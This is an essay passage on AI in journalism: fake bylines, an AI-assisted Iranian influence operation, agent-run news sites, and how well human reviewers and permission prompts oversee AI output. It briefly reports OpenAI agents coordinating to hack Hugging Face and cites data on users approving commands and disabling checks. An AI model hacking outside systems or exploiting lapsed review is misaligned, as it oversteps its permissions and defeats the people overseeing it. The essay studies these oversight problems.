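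Touati had not checked the articles, though someone at Clickout may have. He couldn't have corrected them, because the company had revoked his access on 9 March. After he made a claim under European data protection law, Clickout removed his name, and the same articles reappeared under a different one. If the company could change the name without changing the text, neither name was good evidence of who wrote it. In July, after the first press report, one of Clickout's German sites came back online with 28 casino articles under Touati's name. He said every change to them was made after he lost access, regardless of when they were first written.

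In both cases the publisher knew, or could easily have known, that the name was false. An outsider can also give a false name to an editor who believes it. OpenAI reported on 8 October 2026 that it had closed ChatGPT accounts behind an operation it called "Bogus Bylines", run by users in Iran. They had invented seven Western journalists and placed almost 100 articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) quoted OpenAI's count of "roughly a dozen" outlets. Infobae's *Una campaña iraní publicó artículos falsos en medios estadounidenses reales utilizando ChatGPT* (2026), which carried the Washington Post's report, gave at least 20. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* noted that OpenAI couldn't say who ran the operation or connect it to the Iranian government.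 OpenAI thought the most likely explanation was a commercial firm working for hire.

One persona, Ervin Hoskins, had a column in the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly in a Florida county of about 15,000 people. Its editor, David Adlerstein, said he found the piece thought-provoking and liked that it wasn't a strident attack on President Trump, which would have annoyed many of his readers. So he had read and judged the piece, but he did not check who Hoskins was, because the column came from PeaceVoice, a small think tank in Oregon that had been sending him articles for years. Hoskins's photograph was AI-generated, according to OpenAI's verification tool.

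Nobody named Ervin Hoskins wrote the column, checked it or could answer for it. It is less certain how much of it a machine wrote. Infobae described the articles as generated with ChatGPT. According to Digital Trends, the operators gave ChatGPT drafts in English, asked it to compare them with a publication's submission rules, approved its edits and then had it write an email to the editor. If people wrote those drafts, an AI detector might have classified some of the articles as human-written, even though the named author was fictitious.

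Other editors have discovered fake contributors through their paperwork. The Mississippi Free Press suspected one when the name on an invoice didn't match the byline, and Wired caught the supposed freelancer "Margaux Blanchard" in the same way. An editor who gets a column through a trusted intermediary may never receive an invoice in the author's name. The operation's reach seems to have been moderate, since OpenAI put it in category four of six on its scale for influence operations, according to Fakti's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda*.

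### How often newspapers tell their readers

These cases became known because a reporter complained or somebody investigated. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, a study by Jenna Russell and colleagues, provides the best evidence of ordinary practice. It found signs of AI in about 9% of 186,000 articles from the websites of 1,528 newspapers in the summer of 2025. Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and machine writing.

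Some of the study's authors work for the company that makes Pangram, so its accuracy needs outside confirmation. The company reports one false alarm in 100,000 news articles. A separate evaluation found a rate of 0.08%. At that rate, a collection of this size would produce about 150 false alarms, compared with the roughly 17,000 articles Pangram flagged. That many errors would hardly affect the total, though they would matter a great deal to a reporter wrongly accused.

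The team then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and looked for any statement that AI had been involved. Seven articles had one (3.5%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 7%). Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed its use and two banned it. The disclosure rate is a little unfair to the newspapers, since the sample included mixed articles and some of those reporters may have used AI only to tidy their prose. Even so, readers can conclude almost nothing from the absence of a label.

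Russell and colleagues also checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one made-up or unsupported claim in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and five of the human-labelled ones. If people reviewed those 41 articles before publication, they left these claims in. AI use may not explain the whole difference. It was more common at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 (9.3% of articles) than at larger ones (1.7%), and small newspapers probably have fewer people to check articles.

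At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, Pangram flagged AI use in about 4.5% of opinion articles and 0.7% of news articles from the same summer. Guest contributors were far more likely to use AI than staff columnists.

Editors disagree about whether a guest's byline is misleading when the guest used AI. In August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller said he had used AI for part of a column in the Wall Street Journal. "My name is on the piece. It's my message," he said. The Journal's opinion editor defended the column as Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. The same month the Financial Times put a note on a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann because he had used AI to condense a longer draft, which the paper's rules forbid. According to Tobitt, the Journal has published no rules on AI for contributors.

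The Journal's position is reasonable for opinion pieces, where readers mainly use the byline to learn whose argument it is. It works less well for news, because a reporter has to check what a council decided before vouching for it, whereas Druckenmiller can vouch for his own views without checking anything.

### What a label does to trust

Readers say they want to know when AI was used, but they trust articles less when told. Trusting News, an organisation that advises newsrooms, found that 94% of people wanted disclosure when AI had written an article, and that 42% were less likely to trust an article with such a disclosure, according to Fast Company Middle East. Futurism's *Wired, Tired* cites a University of Kansas study that also found that readers trusted a news source less when they knew AI had played a part.

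The two findings don't conflict. Used-car buyers, for example, want to know whether a car has been in a crash because they would pay less for one that has.

Experiments can separate the effect of the label from that of the writing by showing people the same text with different labels. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reviews several such experiments. Longoni and colleagues (2022) found that disclosure changed how readers judged identical content. Toff and Simon (2025) and Lee and colleagues (2025) found that readers considered news less credible after learning that a machine had written it. But Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found that labels often did not make a text less persuasive. A label may therefore hurt the publisher by making readers distrust an article, without protecting them from being persuaded by it.

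Whether the lost trust is a bad thing depends on how good the articles are. If machine-written news has more errors, as Russell's fact-check suggests, some extra doubt is sensible. But readers can't tell from a plain "AI" label which articles deserve that doubt, because the label is the same whether an editor compared the article with every source or nobody opened it. Careful publishers therefore lose trust along with careless ones. Both could avoid the loss by not disclosing their use of AI, and few newspapers do disclose it.

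### Should a machine have a byline?

Some publishers are dropping AI bylines while continuing to use AI. Fast Company Middle East reported that Business Insider and Fortune have both ended prominent experiments with such bylines, though ESPN still names its writing bots and CoinDesk uses the byline "AI Boost". The article's author, who publishes machine-written articles on his own site, attributed the change to Google, distrust among readers, and the memory of early failures such as CNET's.

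Google says it doesn't lower a page's ranking merely because AI helped to produce it. But its guidance favours clear authorship, first-hand expertise and accountability, and it has said that listing AI as the author is probably not the best way to disclose its use. Publishers that depend on search traffic therefore have a reason to use a human name instead. How much they gain is uncertain. Graphite found that people had written 86% of the pages that ranked in Google Search, but this could be because their articles were better, whatever the byline. The author says his own articles do better under human names than under his site's AI byline, though he calls his experience limited.

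Google's preference may also reward the wrong publishers. Inventing a false name takes little effort, and Dupré and Christian report that Brown Brothers' sites often appeared at the top of Google News's "For You" page. Nobody has shown that the invented authors helped the sites get there, but they evidently didn't prevent it.

The better argument for dropping AI bylines is about responsibility. Editors and headline writers have always written some of the words under another person's byline. Fast Company Middle East takes the byline to mean "I stand by all these words", which a machine can't do. It can't lose its job or ring the swimming club to apologise. When an article names only a machine, no particular person's reputation is at stake, so the article may get less care.

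That is a good reason to name a person, but it doesn't justify leaving out the machine. The Sacramento Bee has credited rewrites as "edited by" its staff or a senior editor and "produced with AI assistance", so readers learn about both. Without the AI credit, readers would learn about the AI only from a note at the foot of the page or in a desk's biography, which they may not see before they share the story.

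The argument also depends on the named person having agreed to stand by the words. Durbin and Touati did not agree, and under Vetter's policy some McClatchy reporters have no choice. Fast Company Middle East opposes forcing names onto AI content. It proposes that routine editing need no disclosure, that substantial drafting carry a specific note, and that largely automated work carry an account of both the system and the human review. Russell and colleagues also ask newspapers to state publicly which uses of AI need disclosure, and suggest that reporters keep a record of their AI use and that outside contributors declare theirs.

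Dropping the AI byline is defensible on those terms if the person named has read the article and could have stopped it, and if a note about the AI appears beside the name. Using a reporter's name because it may impress Google is much harder to defend, since the publisher benefits equally whether or not she has seen the story. At the Tarnbridge Post, an honest credit for the pool story might read "Drafted by AI from council papers. Checked by Nora Lind, who handles corrections." If Lind read only six of the day's sixty stories, she would have to remove "checked" from the credits on the other 54.

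## How much do people check in newsrooms run by AI agents?

About 30 news sites worldwide leave most of their work to AI agents, according to Jindex, a database by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya. These sites are a small part of the database, which the Reuters Institute says tracks thousands of cases of news organisations adopting AI, with examples from 142 countries.

Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, interviewed five people who run such sites in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy. The five may be more careful than average, because careful operators are probably more willing to explain their methods to a journalist. Their word is the only evidence for much of what their sites do before publication.

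### RuntimeWire and the six-minute story

Ryan Merket, who has spent two decades in technology start-ups, founded RuntimeWire in May 2026. Its best-known story came from Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. OpenAI staff described there how a large group of the company's agents had communicated with one another and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Merket wasn't at the conference. He saw an OpenAI executive's post about the session and took a transcript of the livestream during the talk, according to Salkever's *What if agentic AI is better at the news than humans*. He noticed the disclosure himself and gave the transcript to his agents, which compared it with information about the speakers, official material and records of earlier incidents. He decided the story was worth publishing. The first version appeared about six minutes after he submitted the transcript,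 and three hours before Wired's.

Those six minutes had to cover the agents' research and drafting as well as Merket's own check. A transcript of a forty-minute talk runs to roughly 6,000 words and would take most people about 25 minutes to read, so he can't have read one that long in full. He could have read a 500-word story in two minutes, compared it with the passage he had already noticed, and looked up the speakers' names. That is a decent check of whether the story accurately reports what OpenAI's staff said. To find out whether they were right, he would have had to question them or look for other evidence, and six minutes is barely enough for a phone call. His transcript would also be missing anything the speakers added or qualified later in the talk, just as the committee paper in Tarnbridge was missing Tuesday's vote.

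This story was easier to verify than most because the speakers were publicly disclosing something embarrassing about their own employer and had little reason to exaggerate. A company announcing a product has a strong reason to exaggerate, and the official material that the agents consult would match the announcement.

Merket says he holds a story if the evidence is thin or he can't attribute a central fact. In an interview for La Nacion's *Ryan Merket*, he acknowledged that some readers had wanted more analysis in the Black Hat story and said his approach was to publish the verified core quickly and keep investigating.

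It is less clear whether he approves every story. He told La Nacion that human judgement is indispensable in deciding whether a story is ready. But when he listed his editorial duties for Kahn, he included "deciding what can be published automatically". Every story carries his byline, so his name may appear on automatically published stories he hasn't read. He regards a byline as a declaration of responsibility and says RuntimeWire also publishes notes on which parts of a story were done by humans and which were automated. Those notes are more useful than the byline to a reader who wants to know whether anyone checked the story.

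### Redazione Zero and its charter

Redazione Zero is the Italian site that publishes without human review. Its publisher, the software developer Emilio Salmeri, explained the process to Kahn. Every morning two agents, using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, look for news independently, and automated checks filter what they find. The system chooses and writes the day's stories under a public charter. Other agents then check the facts and can block a story, and a final agent writes an editorial explaining the day's choices. Salmeri sets the rules and safeguards but doesn't select, review or approve any story before publication.

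Separate checkers are useful if they miss different errors. Suppose the writing agents make 100 errors and each of two checkers misses one in ten. If their misses are unrelated, only about one error gets past both. But suppose 20 of the 100 errors came from the sources, for example because a council paper was out of date. Checkers that only compare a story with its sources will both miss all 20, and about 21 errors will get through. Using models from two companies doesn't solve this if both read the same documents. How far Redazione Zero's checkers look beyond a story's sources probably matters more than how many checkers there are.

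The charter bans crime and court stories, medical advice, information about doses, and anything that makes a minor identifiable. Salmeri wrote these limits, but an agent has to apply them. If a council suspends its treasurer over missing money, the story could count as council news or as crime. An agent may treat a list of winners at a school sports day as harmless even though it names children.

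Salmeri takes over after publication, answering readers' objections within 48 hours and making the final decision on whether to correct or withdraw a story. His reason is that the system "does not rule on its own conduct" (quoted in Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*).

The site has published four corrections, including one for a misinterpreted fact-check that its own checkers had let through. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many stories it has published and how many people read them. A site with few readers will get few complaints, however many errors it makes.

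We-News, a second Italian site that relies entirely on AI agents to write its stories, shows what difference Salmeri makes. According to La Mia Finanza's *Il caso We-News e il giornalismo senza giornalisti* (2026), the national journalists' order complained to the communications regulator and the justice ministry that the site had no identifiable journalists and no registered responsible editor. The order said it objected to the disappearance of anyone who checks the sources and answers for the result, not to AI as such.

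Key4biz's *We-News, il sito fatto solo con l'AI*, an opinion piece that traces the site to a Hong Kong company, asked what would have happened if the owners had found a registered journalist to serve as editor. That wouldn't have made the stories more accurate if the journalist couldn't change the rules or remove an article, both of which Salmeri can do. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) argued in a research review that accountability in AI-assisted journalism can't be understood only as a property of the technology, because it first requires editorial authority. On that view, Salmeri's power to overrule his system matters more than another automated check would.

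### Moj Kraj and its pass marks

Moj Kraj covers more than 124 places in Croatia. Software engineer Tihomir Jauk founded it for small communities that get little attention from larger outlets. His system follows over 2,000 sources, including the websites of councils, public bodies and utility companies. It also checks each source's terms of use, privacy policy and attribution rules before using its information, Arab48 reported.

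The system writes about 100 drafts a day and publishes 20 to 30 of them. Automated tests score each draft for accuracy, language, tone and neutrality, and reject any that gets less than 80% for neutrality. Neither Arab48 nor Abu-Fadel describes anyone reading the drafts that pass.

Discarding 70 or 80 drafts a day doesn't show that the tests are strict, because many of the drafts may be bad. "Tarnbridge pool to close for nine months" would get a high score for neutrality even if it were false. Scoring drafts on their writing can also eliminate important news, since a clumsy draft about a cancelled school bus may fail while a fluent one about a flower show passes.

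The subjects Moj Kraj covers make this arrangement safer than it sounds. A water company knows its own plans best, so when it says it will cut off a street's water on Thursday, a story that matches the notice is very likely to be right when it appears. A mayor's explanation of why a new road is late needs more scrutiny because he has an interest in the answer. An accurate summary of his statement could pass every test and still repeat a false excuse.

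### Where a person reads the drafts

At Tucson Daily Brief in Arizona, the founder, technology journalist Nicholas De Leon, lets the AI system publish routine stories automatically but reviews more sensitive ones before publication. A tool he calls a "live AI reporter" records and transcribes livestreamed council meetings, then drafts stories for him to edit and check. If Tarnbridge streamed its meetings, a system like this would have picked up the postponement that Lind's agents missed.

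De Leon says the drafts are about 90% ready for publication. He still has to check each draft in full, because nobody has marked the 10% that needs work. Noticing that a draft left out an important remark takes much longer than comparing a quotation with the recording, because a three-hour meeting produces around 27,000 words.

Journal Métro, in Montreal, seems to have the most thorough check of the five. Its former owner went bankrupt in 2023, which closed more than 30 local outlets. Two years later the technology entrepreneur Pierre-Antoine Fradet bought the rights to the paper and relaunched it with one human employee, the editor-in-chief Olivier Robichaud. AI tools follow press releases and reports and write the drafts. Robichaud verifies each draft, adds context and, when necessary, asks the people affected for a response. If someone had asked the woman whose café faced demolition for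 a response, she would have learned of the plan before she saw it on Facebook.

Mediahuis, the Belgian publisher whose experiment Tobitt described, also has a person review and publish each story. Other agents check the story for factual errors and legal problems first, which saves the reviewer work but may make her less inclined to look for them herself. A publisher with around 25 titles has an advantage over these small sites because it can give the job to someone who didn't build the system and has less reason to think well of it.

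The table sets out what a person does at each site, mostly according to the people who run it.

| Site | Person decides | Person sees before publication | Person can stop | Who signs or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuntimeWire | Standards, what is news, what may run automatically | The Black Hat story; unclear for the rest | Stories he approves himself | Merket, in every byline |
| Redazione Zero | Rules, barred subjects, corrections | Nothing | Nothing story by story; can withdraw articles later | Salmeri, as publisher |
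| Moj Kraj | Tests and pass marks | No review reported | No story-by-story veto reported | Not reported |
| Tucson Daily Brief | Which items need review | Council stories and other sensitive items | The items he reviews | De Leon, who runs the site |
| Journal Métro | Whether a draft is fit to publish | Every AI draft | Any AI draft | Robichaud, as editor-in-chief |
| Mediahuis trial | Whether to publish | Every finished story | Any story | Not reported |

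### Fast approval or responsibility afterwards

Merket oversaw the Black Hat story more closely before publication than Salmeri oversees any of his stories. Merket found the disclosure, knew where it came from and could have stopped the article. Much of this oversight took place before the six minutes began.

If he had first seen the story as a finished draft and approved it in thirty seconds, he would have exercised less oversight than Salmeri. Someone reading that quickly can catch a garbled sentence or an absurd claim, but has no time to open the source. Salmeri's rules apply to every story at any hour, and keep at least the obvious court cases off the site. His readers can also find out that nobody has checked the stories, whereas a publisher who approves drafts in thirty seconds can still advertise human review. Someone who approves quickly therefore oversees more than Salmeri only if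 he has also looked at the evidence.

Salmeri's own arrangement has a serious weakness. Of the four components of oversight (knowledge, observation, control and intervention), he is weakest on observation, because he depends on readers to report errors that his agents miss. Corrections may also come late. If a story appears at seven in the morning and a reader objects at noon, the site can keep its promise by replying at noon two days later, when most of the story's readers have moved on. Checking even five published stories a week against evidence that his agents hadn't used would fix much of this.

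### What outsiders can confirm

Nobody seems to have independently audited the accuracy of any of these sites. Abu-Fadel noted that Kahn's report did not include an audit and covered only small operations. Her own article is a minor example of the same division of labour, since an AI tool drafted it and she edited it.

Outsiders can confirm some of the founders' claims. Anyone can read Redazione Zero's charter or look for Merket's name on a RuntimeWire story, and Abu-Fadel reported that all the sites label AI-generated work. But readers can't see the stories RuntimeWire holds back, the drafts Moj Kraj rejects or the changes De Leon makes.

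The founders' descriptions aren't always consistent either. *Catalina man uses AI journalism skills to create free Tucson news site*, from the local television station KGUN 9, reported De Leon's claim that he checks the facts two or three times "before anything is published". That can't be true of the items his site publishes automatically. He may have meant only the council stories, since he also told the station that he writes or edits half the site himself.

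A useful audit could be small. Suppose a fact-checker took 100 of Moj Kraj's published stories at random and found no serious errors. She could be 95% confident that the serious error rate was below about 3%, although at 30 stories a day that would still allow nearly one story with a serious error every day. She would have to call the councils and companies involved, because comparing each story with its source would only repeat the check the software had already done.

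### The case for more local news

The founders compare their sites with the alternative, which is often no coverage at all. De Leon points out that Tucson has only one newspaper left and a few television stations. Jauk says traditional outlets don't always have the time or money to follow small local sources. That is surely true for a list as long as his, since checking 2,000 sources once, at fifteen seconds each, would take a person more than eight hours, not counting time to write.

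Agents also make this work cheap. TWiT's *How Nicholas de Leon Is Using AI to Build a Local Newsroom* put the cost of running Tucson Daily Brief at less than $40 a month. Florent Daudens, who founded an agent platform for journalists, told Aspen Digital that a good prompt saves a reporter twenty minutes, while a workflow that brings her in at the right decision points changes how much she can cover in a week. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but Jauk's list of sources supports it.

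Coverage has increased less than one might expect from the number of sources. If Moj Kraj spread its 20 to 30 daily stories evenly over 124 places, each would get one every four to six days. That is still a gain for a village that had none. For notices about water, roads and buses, I expect most residents are better off with an unreviewed story than with no story, provided the site corrects mistakes quickly.

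When a story accuses somebody, though, no coverage may be better than unreviewed coverage. Redazione Zero makes a similar distinction by banning some subjects, and Tucson Daily Brief does so by sending sensitive stories to a person.

Agent-run sites also depend on work that other people pay for. Tucson Daily Brief gathers articles from several news organisations, including KGUN. If those organisations closed, it could still cover a streamed council meeting but would have much less to summarise. Merket told La Nacion that AI changes the cost of monitoring and initial research, but doesn't replace expertise or relationships with sources. He said it was a fantasy to think one can get rid of journalists and keep journalism.

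It is uncertain whether these sites will keep their current human checks. ECO's *Como vai a inteligência artificial mudar as notícias?* (2026) covered predictions the Reuters Institute collected from 17 experts, including one that newsrooms might quietly abandon the "human in the loop". Salmeri never had one and says so. De Leon has one, but his site isn't yet profitable, and because the software is so cheap, his own time is probably its largest cost. If he wants to cover more meetings without hiring anyone, the easiest way is to spend less time checking each draft.

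## Can human reviewers keep up with what agents produce?

Moj Kraj's agents write about 100 drafts a day. A person who spent six minutes on each would need ten hours, without a break. Six minutes is enough to read a short article and open its main source, but not to make a phone call. With a second reviewer, each would work five hours. But the site's owner can probably double the agents' output by changing a setting, and would then have to hire two more people to keep the same hours.

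Better drafts save some of this time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that adapting the software to each doctor's way of writing reduced editing of AI-drafted replies to patients by 26%. If that saving applied to the full six minutes per draft, 100 drafts would still take 7.4 hours. Unwanted drafts take time too. One New York health system had software draft a reply to every patient message, although 80% of messages got no reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that its staff used 19.4% of the drafts.

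### What a partial check lets through

A reviewer with too little time has to skip some drafts or read them all faster. Suppose a share *p* of the drafts is faulty, she reads a random share *c* of all drafts, and she catches and fixes a share *d* of the faulty ones she reads. The share published with a fault is then *p*(1 − *cd*). If 5% of 1,000 drafts are faulty, there are 50 faulty drafts. If she reads everything and catches 60% of the faulty drafts she reads, 20 are published. If she reads only 20% of the drafts and catches faults at the same rate, she catches six and 44 are published.

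Reading faster raises *c*, the share of drafts a reviewer reads, but lowers *d*, the share of faults she catches in them. A reviewer who has time to read half the drafts and catches 60% of their faults stops 30% of all faults. If she spends half as long on each draft, she can read them all, and she stops more faults overall if her catch rate falls to 40% but fewer if it falls to 20%.

The real value of *p* is hard to find because outsiders see only what is left after review. For example, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports that 41% of AI-labelled articles still had an unsupported claim after review. Even if all of those AI-labelled articles had been faulty as drafts, review can't have fixed more than about 59% of them.

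A larger random sample reveals more about the agents. If a fraction *p* of items is faulty, the chance that *n* checks find at least one faulty item is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a fault rate of 2%, 50 checks have a 64% chance of finding one, and it takes 149 checks to reach 95%. Even when *n* checks find no faults, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, so 50 clean checks are compatible with a fault rate of 6%.

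Both formulas assume that the checker misses nothing. With a checker who catches only 60% of faults, the chance of finding one in 50 checks drops from 64% to 45%, and the limit after 50 clean checks rises from 6% to 10%. Nora Lind would learn more about her agents by spending half an hour on each of five stories a week than by counting how many of her two-minute checks found no faults.

### How many errors people catch

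The 60% above is an assumption. Experiments give very different answers, partly because they test different people on different tasks.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which doctors trained to use AI diagnosed six cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the doctors who got suggestions without added errors. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was about 23 points lower. The newsletter attributes the drop to AI exposure, but both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial measures the effect of bad advice rather than the effect of using AI.

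Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to accept or reject a suggested revision to computer code in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. The revision was correct for some participants and incorrect for others. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the surrounding code was complex. Labelling the revision as the work of a person or of AI made no statistically supported difference. Knowing that an agent wrote a draft may not make editors read it more carefully, and a complicated planning story probably needs far more than the average two minutes.

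In a very small study, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), professional journalists used AI to turn articles into scripts for short news videos and missed errors. The resulting scripts contained six major errors, four of which came from the AI. One script had a character talk about "training my own railings". When an editor asked whether this was a local expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." The count includes only errors left in the scripts, so it doesn't show what share the journalists caught, and some of the errors were matters of style, such as empty dialogue.

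The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Lind's screen discourages corrections in the same way if she can publish a story with one click but has to open an editor and rewrite it to fix an error.

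People also reject AI advice that is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy on an identification task. Participants gave their own answer before seeing an AI's. The public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

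In both experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that this order is a known way to reduce over-reliance, so the low rates may not carry over to an editor who starts from a finished draft. Lind could copy the method by reading the committee paper and writing her own headline before opening the agents' story. She would very likely have written "recommends". But doing this for sixty stories would take most of the time the agents were meant to save.

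Professionals with something at stake also seem to do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found weak evidence of it or none. But experts can still be misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. An editor whose agents have performed well for their first month is in much the same position as those radiologists after the first ten mammograms.

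Human review can work well when the reviewer already knows what the text should say. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical appointments, cites a study in which human review of notes made by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who was in the room can compare the note with what she remembers, as the Plain Dealer's reporters can with a meeting they attended. Reviewing each note still took a mean of 4.5 minutes in one simulation. Omissions may be especially hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong.

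### What a 97% approval rate means

Programming agents often ask permission before they run a command. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's engineers blame "approval fatigue", a gradual loss of attention.

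The rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since most commands are harmless. The comparison with plans is more informative, because users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. A rejection may only mean that the user wants something else, but the figure suggests that people look closely when the question is worth their time. A publisher could ask Lind to approve the morning's list of sixty proposed stories, where she might notice that the list omits the school bus, and then spend her remaining time on a few drafts.

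In Anthropic's data, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In the formula, *c* was 100%, because a person decided on every command, and *d* was less than 14%.

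The company published these figures to announce that the classifier would replace most requests, so it had an interest in making human approval look bad. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But low stakes don't explain why they did worse as the session went on. If Lind's attention declines similarly, the last of her sixty stories will get the weakest check, so she should start with the stories that accuse somebody.

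### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how code review changed at one software company as AI increased the company's output. It follows 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and analyses 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

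The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably accounts for only part of this, since developers chose for themselves when to start using it. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46. The new pull requests were larger, so developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

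The company's total output rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing it rose 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person reviewed with at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that a person approved without a comment stayed at about half.

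Because output tripled, the shares understate the change. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number without human review rose from about 11 to about 99. People reviewed more code than before but still fell behind, with the number of pull requests that had a written human comment rising from about 39 to 65.

The usual measures of quality hardly moved. The share of pull requests that were merged slipped from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. Developers followed their AI-written changes with bug fixes no more often than with new features. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

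It is much weaker evidence that the lost human review didn't matter. A high merge rate, like a low rejection rate, may only mean that reviewers have become lenient. A reversal happens only if somebody notices a fault and undoes the whole change instead of patching it. Reversals per developer rose 1.4 times at the usage level of April 2026, but their share of pull requests fell because the number of pull requests rose faster. Neither measure captures outages, faults that surface a year later, or code that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

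The flat reversal rate has at least three possible explanations. Developers and their tools may have made fewer mistakes, the AI reviewers may have caught the mistakes that people used to catch, or the faults may not have been found yet. The company's data aren't enough to tell which explanations are correct. Redazione Zero's four corrections are hard to interpret for similar reasons.

The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and it may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. Comments per line of code also fell, which suggests that reviewers were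 paying less attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by a person and an AI together closed without explicit review.

### Choosing what to read

A reviewer who can't read everything can read what is most likely to be wrong or to do harm. Suppose the riskiest 20% of the 1,000 items contain 60% of the faults. Reading only those would stop 18 of the 50 faulty items and let 32 through. Reading a random 20% would let 44 through. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* works roughly this way. He lets the agent run unsupervised on his own code, but when it reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he checks the result himself.

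The gain depends on who sorts the items. If the agents rate their own drafts, the errors they are confident about will go unread. The pool story would have gone unread, since every fact in it matched the committee paper. Sorting by subject is cruder, but confident errors are less likely to go unread. Lind can read every story that reports a closure, however the agents rate it.

Sorting drafts by risk can also make reviewers careless with the ones that aren't flagged. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested an AI system that advised clinicians but withheld its advice in some cases. Withholding advice reduced the overall harm from wrong advice but increased false negatives, where clinicians missed a real problem, perhaps because some of them took the lack of advice as reassurance. Reviewers may take the lack of a flag the same way, which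 is a reason to keep checking a few low-risk drafts at random.

Planted errors can also help a reviewer estimate how much she has missed. If she catches six of ten planted errors and finds 12 real faults in the same batch, the batch probably had about 20 real faults, and she missed about eight. With only ten planted errors, though, the real total could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 46. The estimate also fails if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, had this problem when he planted errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. His first set was so obvious that the test was useless, and he had to start deleting passages as well as inserting mistakes.

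It is less certain that regularly planting errors would also keep reviewers alert. It might, because people look harder for things they expect to find, but Anthropic planted only one dangerous command per session, so its test can't settle the question.

### When the checker is another model

AI reviewers don't get tired, and they are very cheap. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten papers and ran the papers through eleven AI reviewers, some of them the same model on different settings. The best caught 71, at about four cents per error, and the worst caught 30. AI reviewers can also catch more errors when given more computation. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed 55 plausible but wrong changes to Django, a widely used web framework. All three accepted fewer of these changes on a high-effort setting than on a low one.

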